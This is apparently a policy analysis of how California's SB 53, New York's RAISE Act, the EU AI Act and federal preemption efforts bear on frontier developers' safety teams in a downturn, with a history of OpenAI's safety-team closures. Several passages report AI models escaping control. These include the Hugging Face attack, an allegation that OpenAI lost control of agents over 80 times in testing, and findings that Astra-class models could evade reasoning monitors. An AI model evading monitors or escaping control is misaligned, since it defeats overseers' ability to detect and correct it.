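OpenAI might not need to delete anything, however, because the document commits it to few specific tests. OpenAI commits to running "a suite of scalable evaluations" before release and to considering further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". OpenAI could cut the suite from, say, 40 evaluations to 12 and still fit this description.

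Some of OpenAI's commitments are firmer. The company writes that it "maintains response teams" to investigate safety incidents and that it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, the company could not close every response team without first changing the framework. This sets a minimum staffing level of a sort, though two people on each team might be enough to meet it.

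### Falling below the thresholds

A fall in revenue would not free the best-known developers from SB 53. OpenAI's revenue would have to drop by 99% to get below the law's $500 million threshold. Google DeepMind could lose all its income and still be a large frontier developer, because the law counts its affiliates' revenue.

The threshold matters more for younger companies. Suppose a company takes in $700 million in 2027 and $400 million in 2028. Because the law uses the preceding year's revenue, the company keeps its full duties throughout 2028, when it is probably making its deepest cuts. On January 1, 2029, it stops being a large frontier developer and no longer needs a framework or risk summaries. It must still publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention smaller developers. Unless the state can enforce those duties under some other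 law, compliance then depends on the company's goodwill.

The compute threshold could remove much more work from the law's scope. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has done so. The definition sets no expiry date for that status. But most of the duties apply only to models above the threshold.

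| Duty | Who owes it | Does it cover a model below 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers (risk summaries only from large ones) | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | No, though the law encourages them |
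| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Anonymous channel for internal reports | Large frontier developers | Yes |

If Kaplan's figures are right, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for most of the models it released in 2026. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but for those models the work depends on its commercial value and the convictions of the company's leaders. The EU's lower threshold still covers models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

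A downturn would push more models below the compute threshold, since a company short of cash has a strong reason to train with less compute. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. A company that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for initial training and 0.3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model. If it cuts the second figure to 0.1 × 10^26, it saves money on computing and no longer owes a transparency report. The definition doesn't mention compute used on a larger model whose outputs help train a smaller one, so the company might recover some of the lost ability by training on such outputs while staying below the threshold.

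Outsiders would struggle to tell which models the law covers. Kaplan added that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high, so a watchdog could easily accuse a company of skipping a report it was never required to file. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets them. Any update would require the Legislature to change the law.

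### Employees who report a cut

A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a danger or violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company, or use a contract to prevent the report. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

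SB 53's whistleblower protections could matter a good deal in a round of layoffs. Suppose a manager has to dismiss four of ten testers, and one of the ten has just reported a skipped test to the Attorney General. If she loses her job and sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief during the case and award her legal fees if she wins. A careful manager might well keep her, but that would not protect the team's budget.

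The clause also doesn't cover everything a safety employee might want to report, because cutting safety work is not in itself a violation. If the framework still commits the company to the biology trial, the tester can report that the company skipped it. If the company removed the trial from the framework first, she would need grounds to believe that the cut creates a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult to show for a test that might have found nothing.

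A long-horizon alignment researcher may not be a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a researcher who reported lawbreaking. But SB 53 does not require companies to fund such research, so closing a team that does it would rarely give anyone a violation to report.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has twice publicly accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety policies. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its older policy on severe risks. That classification calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place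 before release.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the policy, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate independently for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had given this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

OpenAI may have been right about what its policy meant. But a company that needs to save money would find it even easier to interpret an ambiguous promise narrowly than to amend it. As long as the change doesn't count as a material modification, the company doesn't have to publish a new framework or justify the change.

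The second accusation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for SB 53 and published in May 2026. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of them, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company had not assigned a tier in any category to any of its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

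OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own models demonstrated in July with the Hugging Face attack.

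Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their frameworks, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, its reports arguably left out a result. If it assigned none, it has to rely on the words "where appropriate and practicable" and on its description of the loss-of-control tiers as mostly "exploratory". The accusation also holds only if all three models used more than 10^26 operations.

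It matters for safety budgets whether OpenAI skipped the safety work or did the work without assigning a tier. OpenAI tested Astra for behavior that could lead to a loss of control and found that models of the Astra class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, largely when testers told them to try. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These results are relevant to the second loss-of-control tier, which describes a model that can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI therefore seems to have done at least part of the work, though nobody outside the company could determine Astra's tier from the results.

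Publishing a tier would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, and the company was spending freely at the time, so a shortage of money can't explain the omission. The maximum penalty would be $3 million for three violations, or $12 million if a court counted each of the 12 missing ratings separately.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month he served the company with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company over the attack (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

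The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

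The older laws appeal to the state because it wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works as well as impose penalties. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model around the clock, the company would have to pay for the staff and computing power even in a bad year, and it couldn't remove that duty by editing its framework. SB 53 allows such cases because its duties apply in addition to those under other laws. A breach of SB 53 might also support the claim of unlawful business practices.

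The case is less encouraging about regulators' ability to detect violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the Attorney General had trouble getting details even when investigating a famous accident. He would presumably find it harder to learn that a company had quietly cut a testing team from 15 people to nine. He does not appear to have taken any public action over the missing risk tiers.

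### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

The Hugging Face attack did not trigger any disclosure duty under SB 53, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident largely explains why. The attack compromised another company's systems, but it didn't injure anyone or come close to $1 billion in reported damage. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

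On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, became the first major AI developer to ask California to amend the law. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection throughout development against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

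Such an amendment would give a monitoring team much better legal support. Its work would be compulsory whenever a covered model was in training, so a company couldn't postpone it until launch. In a downturn, the duty would still shrink with the number of training runs, and a company could avoid it by keeping its models below 10^26 training operations. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to ask for the amendment, since it was already paying for more monitoring after the attack and the change would make its rivals pay too.

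The request came ten days before the deadline for passing ordinary bills in the two-year legislative session, and California does not appear to have adopted it by early December. A new session begins on December 7, 2026. If legislators adopt the request without raising the maximum penalty, a developer that ignores the new monitoring duty would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

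## New York, Washington and Brussels: whether the laws themselves last

In the calculations for the EU and California, the law stays the same while a company's finances get worse. But legislators can repeal a mandate, postpone it or override it, and some have done so while AI companies were booming. New York weakened its AI safety law before it took effect, and the EU has postponed a large part of the AI Act. The White House wants to stop states from regulating AI development at all.

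### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than California's SB 53. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. A 70% chance of a single $10 million fine would have been about enough to save the hypothetical testing team, which costs $7 million more than its commercial value.

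Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the strongest parts of the law and brought it close to SB 53, without the pressure of a downturn.

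The final text of New York's law, available from the New York State Senate, has the same revenue and training compute thresholds as California's SB 53 and requires the safety framework to cover the same ten subjects. As in California, a company can delete a test from its framework without anyone's approval. The two laws differ more in how the state supervises companies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
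|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how the company "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Less frequent summaries of risk from internal use | The company informs the state | The state must agree |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
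| Registration with the state | None | At least every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

The 72-hour deadline protects an on-call team less than it seems to, because New York copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't have counted under New York's law either.

The words "in detail" may matter more for safety budgets. OpenAI promises "a suite of scalable evaluations" in its framework, and New York could argue that this phrase doesn't describe anything in detail. The state can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, so a vague framework is riskier there than in California. A company that has to name its tests must also run them until it changes the framework.

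New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and the office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. It could require each developer to report how many people test its models and how much computing power they get. Those reports would reveal a cut from 15 testers to nine, while the reporting required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act as written would not. There's no sign yet that the office plans to require them. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul has talked about requiring a "kill switch".

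The office's funding should hold up well in a recession because large developers have to pay its costs, so a fall in the state's tax revenue would not directly affect the office. If five developers shared a $5 million budget equally and one went bankrupt, the other four would each pay $1.25 million instead of $1 million. However, the office is starting from almost nothing, having made its first full-time hire only in September 2026.

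Only the state's Attorney General, not the office, can sue a company for breaking its framework. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The fees cover the Department of Financial Services, so her unit presumably depends on the ordinary state budget and would have to compete for money in a bad year.

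### What a second state adds

A company would probably write one framework for both states, so breaking a promise in it could violate both laws. The table shows how many violations would make it worth keeping the testing team if each one received the maximum penalty.

| Chance of paying the penalties | California alone | New York alone | Both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 15 | 6 | 5 |
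| 10% | 71 | 25 | 19 |

These figures assume that the $3 million maximum applies from the second violation on, even within one lawsuit. If New York had to win a case before it could charge the higher amount, the numbers in the last column would be 4, 8 and 36.

A second law also makes repeal less useful to a company. Suppose California suspended SB 53 in 2028 to help its technology industry through a recession. A large developer whose models operate in New York would still have to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. It could drop the anonymous reporting channel for employees and file fewer documents with California, but this would save very little. To drop the framework, it would also have to persuade New York to suspend its law, as well as Illinois, which has passed its own frontier AI law, as described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

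This protection doesn't work against Congress, which could override all three laws at once. Each new state law may even strengthen the case for an override, since companies can complain about a patchwork of rules. Hochul's amendments weakened that complaint by making New York's duties resemble California's.

The laws may also last because they require so little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A company has little reason to spend money and lose goodwill fighting a duty that costs it a few salaries. But such a small duty doesn't protect an expensive safety team from cuts. The provisions that could have done so, such as SB 1047's independent audits and New York's $10 million penalty, did not survive even while the industry was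 prospering.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them.

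An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration needs either a court ruling against the law or an act of Congress that overrides it (preemption).

The administration's broadest argument in court is that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", a phrase from a White House policy framework described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument has a mixed record. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork it affects. Companies might do better with a free-speech claim, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act compel them to publish documents.

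The Justice Department's best-known case against a state AI law so far is xAI's lawsuit over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which the department joined in April 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Congress has come closer to overriding the frontier laws, though not very close. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Late that year House Republican leaders, with Trump's backing, tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, but not laws on its use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes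 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the act could preempt all three state frontier laws.

If Congress had passed the draft to take effect in January 2027, it could have voided the state duties until January 2030, so they might not have applied in a 2028 downturn. Developers would still have had safety duties, because the draft has its own frontier rules, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the states'. LawAI, a research institute, calls the draft the best federal attempt so far but thinks Congress should not pass it in its current form. It wants the bill to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

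Relying on a single federal regulator is also risky. With three states enforcing similar duties, the others can still act if one loses interest or staff. The draft would write into law the federal centre that evaluates AI models and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director. That centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent changes in the centre's staff and leadership have affected its capacity and independence.

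The draft also divided Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut it within a week. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, with three sponsors from each party (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

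The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. WilmerHale counts 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. That is enough to block a Republican preemption bill, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would require 34 more seats in the House and 12 more in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes that the new Congress wants stricter rules while the administration still prefers a light touch, and hopes they will settle on modest regulation.

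The state laws will therefore probably survive until at least January 2029, when the next president takes office. If they are overridden, it will most likely be through a deal in which Democrats accept preemption in return for federal duties. A downturn might make such a deal easier to reach, since companies could argue that a single set of rules would save money at no cost to the government.

Even without a new law, Congress could make it riskier to cut a safety team. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas about how companies test models before release and monitor them afterward. A committee could ask for safety-team headcounts, which no statute requires companies to publish. But the firm also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which amounts to advising developers to promise less if their legal duties depend on what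 their own frameworks promise.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules, and the EU adopted the part on AI in 2026. That part mainly postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as choosing job applicants or as a safety component in products such as lifts.

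| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

A company that sells software for screening job applicants thus has 16 more months to comply. If its sales collapse in early 2027, it can put off hiring people to test the software for bias and write the required documentation. The delay did not affect OpenAI's duty to test its most capable models.

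The Commission argued for the delay largely on grounds of competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report that heavy and inconsistent regulation was holding back European technology companies. The Commission estimated that its digital simplification plans would save businesses and public bodies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also wanted the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

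In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties for those models began on schedule in August.

The rules for the most capable models probably survived because they affect few companies, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers all over Europe. The model rules had also already taken effect when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and a duty is easier to postpone before companies have hired people to meet it and officials have begun to supervise it.

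That is mildly reassuring for safety teams at the largest developers. But the competitiveness argument would be more persuasive in a recession, especially if a European developer such as Mistral were in trouble. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more work by having it supervise many AI products built on their makers' own general-purpose models. Unless its staff grows accordingly, the Office will have less time to read Model Reports, and developers could become less likely to get caught breaking the rules, even though their duties haven't changed.

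### Whether a downturn would loosen the rules

A downturn might lead legislators to weaken these laws. When companies are laying people off, legislators want to save jobs, and a regulated industry can blame its losses on regulation. AI companies could also argue that Chinese rivals would overtake them. New York and the EU made their concessions when the industry was growing fast, so they might well make larger ones if it were shrinking.

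The counterargument is that accidents and public concern create pressure for stricter regulation. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to ask California for a stricter law and the state to sue the company. By September, lawmakers in Washington were showing broader willingness to regulate AI, although McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, cautions that they may not act quickly.

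November's events are also evidence against a simple link between falling share prices and looser rules. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and attributes the fall partly to the election. If this is right, the prospect of tighter rules helped cause the fall. But we can't infer from this what the same politicians would do after a year of layoffs.

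Public concern may not help safety teams much, either. WilmerHale writes that candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A legislator could respond to all of these by taxing data centers and restricting chatbots for minors, without requiring more tests for dangerous capabilities.

The 2008 financial crisis shows that one shock can loosen some rules and tighten others. In early 2009, American banks complained about accounting rules that made them write down assets to very low market prices. On March 12, members of a House subcommittee pressed the head of the board that sets those rules to relax them, and the board did so on April 2. The main tightening was the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which came 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It required stricter supervision and regular stress tests for large banks. Congress eased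 some of those requirements in 2018, after almost nine years of economic growth.

The banks got relief within weeks, but the stricter rules arrived after the worst was over. An AI developer makes its cuts in the first months of a downturn, so a law that Congress passes two years later would come too late to keep its safety team together.

The cause of the shock probably matters too. Banks had helped cause the 2008 crisis, which made it hard for them to argue against regulation for long. Polluters had not caused the 2020 pandemic, and on March 26 of that year the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it generally did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring and reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. The policy applied from March 13 until the end of August. A downturn that began with a catastrophic AI accident would be more like 2008, and legislators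 would probably tighten the rules. If investors simply lost patience with AI companies' losses, nobody would have an obvious reason to blame weak safety rules, and appeals for temporary relief would be more persuasive.

The agency did not need Congress to change any law, and the people who enforce the AI laws would not need new legislation either. California's Attorney General could decide not to pursue companies that send their risk summaries late during a recession, and the AI Office could accept a thinner Model Report from a developer in financial trouble. Every duty would remain in the statute, but p would fall to almost zero for that work. Repealing SB 53 would take a public vote in the legislature, but outsiders might never learn that a regulator had stopped asking for confidential documents.

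## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and it disputes a report that it closed a fourth in July 2026. The first two closures came before the company had any legal safety duties and the later changes came after, which allows a rough comparison. OpenAI was growing throughout, and its annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Its record can therefore show what the law left managers free to change while they had plenty of money, but not how much more they would cut if the money ran out or whether another developer would have made the same choices.

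### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in mid-2023. The team did long-term alignment research, looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated that computing power. The team got far less, and it came from the regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

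The wording of the promise gave OpenAI some flexibility. "Secured to date" tied it to the computing power the company had in 2023. If OpenAI had 1,000 chips then and 2,000 a year later, the promised 20% would be 200 chips, or 10% of the later total. The promise also set no amount for each year, so the company could have said that most of the compute would come later. But growth alone can't explain the gap, because OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold for 2% of the total to equal the promised amount, and the team lasted less than a year.

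No AI safety law required OpenAI to keep this promise. If OpenAI made the same promise today in its SB 53 framework, breaking it would be a violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The framework OpenAI published in May 2026 does not specify a share of compute or a number of staff.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), about 30 people across the company had been working on the safety of future, human-level AI, and only about 16 remained by August. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

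Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up", so even a law that prohibited OpenAI from closing the Superalignment team might not have kept them. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so closing the team did not end all of its research.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, was resigning. The AI Act was already law, but its duties for general-purpose models would not take effect for another ten months. According to The Decoder, safety evaluations were still voluntary in the US and the UK when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

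### Changes after the laws took effect

By February 2026, both SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied to OpenAI. That month, Platformer first reported that the company had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams (*OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

Despite its name, Mission Alignment may not have done much alignment research. Platformer describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) points out that OpenAI itself had described the team's focus as making AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Under either description, neither law required the team or most of its work.

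The Preparedness team is the more useful case because much of its work is now compulsory. It assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly called this streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing. TNW reported that nobody appears to have lost a job.

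OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic in February.

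Both sides seem to agree that different people now lead each subject. They disagree mainly about whether those people still form a team, but the answer makes no difference under SB 53 or the AI Act.

| Team and date of change | Safety law in force | Did it require the team? | Did it require the team's tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | None | No | No |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | AI Act, but no duties yet for general-purpose models | No | No |
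| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | SB 53 and the EU duties | No | Mostly no |
| Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | SB 53 and the EU duties | No | Mostly yes |

SB 53 would have protected the Preparedness team if OpenAI had promised in its framework to maintain one. The first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted in December 2023, set up a dedicated team. But the document OpenAI wrote for SB 53 assigns responsibility to companies within the group, OpenAI OpCo LLC for the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU's Code. It mentions a "Head of Preparedness" only in a list of people who may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI could leave that post empty without breaking any promise in the document, since the others on the list could still propose changes.

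The EU's Code comes closer to regulating how a company is organized, because Measures 8.1 and 8.2 call for assigned responsibilities and appropriate resources. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a heading for each of these. But the Code doesn't require the people who do the work to be in one department. Even if the Commission had objected to the change at the end of July, it couldn't have fined OpenAI at the time, because its enforcement powers only began on August 2.

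### Whether the work continued

Some of the work associated with Preparedness clearly continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI judged that an unreleased model might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote the Preparedness Framework. The pause was presumably expensive, and someone at the company still had enough authority to make it happen.

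The laws required these tasks but may not be why they survived. OpenAI had been doing such assessments since 2023, and it had just had a very public accident. The pause also fits OpenAI's voluntary policy better than the framework it wrote for SB 53 and the Code. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the voluntary policy, requires the company to halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal framework has no such rule, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

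The coalition lists other differences. For example, the voluntary policy says that OpenAI will, in some circumstances, work with outside evaluators if they are available, while the legal document says only that it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI (2026) presents the gap as a strength, since its voluntary policy includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. That is a fair description, but those extra practices are also the ones a company could drop in a downturn with the least legal risk. (The Code's own rules on outside evaluation would still apply in the EU.)

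The voluntary policy also leaves the budget to the people under the most pressure to save money. The chief executive or a delegate is responsible for funding the safeguards and makes the final decision to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the same leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it.

### Spreading safety staff through research

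The Preparedness change followed a larger one earlier in July, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader, Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. OpenAI had now placed safety under a research lead for the second time in less than two years, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

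Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. There are good reasons for this. A tester who works beside the people training a model can raise a problem early in training, when it may be easy to fix. A separate department might not see the model until a month before launch, and researchers may never read its warnings. TNW notes that many security organizations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for similar reasons.

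Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, because its boss also wants the model to ship. It may also become unclear who is responsible for assessing the risks as a whole. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved both hacking skill and models escaping control, and a company that assigned those subjects to different people would need someone to consider them together. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a more cynical kind of reorganization from 2024, in which a company dissolves an inconvenient team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

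The merger may also put OpenAI outside the safe harbor in Measure 8.1, which calls for a separate risk executive, because Glaese's title covers both research and safety. OpenAI could argue that Jain fills that role, or that its arrangement is adequate even without the safe harbor.

It is hard to say whether safety testers would survive a downturn better in one department or spread across research groups. Suppose a company has 15 testers and has to dismiss 20% of all its staff. If the testers form one department, it loses three people, and its head can complain to the board. If they are spread evenly across five research groups of 30 people, each group's manager has to dismiss six, and a manager whose bonus depends on the model's performance might start with the three testers. The company could lose all 15 without anyone having decided to stop testing. It could also lose none, if the testers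 had become useful in everyday research. A central department's losses don't depend on the choices of five separate managers, but a single executive can close it.

Spreading safety staff across groups also makes cuts harder to see. An official could in principle use a Model Report to add up the testers in five groups, but no such report covers the rest of the safety staff.

A company can lose experience in a reorganization even if it keeps every job. A law that requires the company to fill a post can't make it keep the person who knows how the work is done. By mid-August, OpenAI had lost Heidecke, Achiam, its head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

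### The agreement with California's Attorney General

OpenAI also has a legal commitment that no other developer shares, and it protects a board committee. The company began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the nonprofit still controls. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several of them would matter if money ran short:

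- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, for free. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

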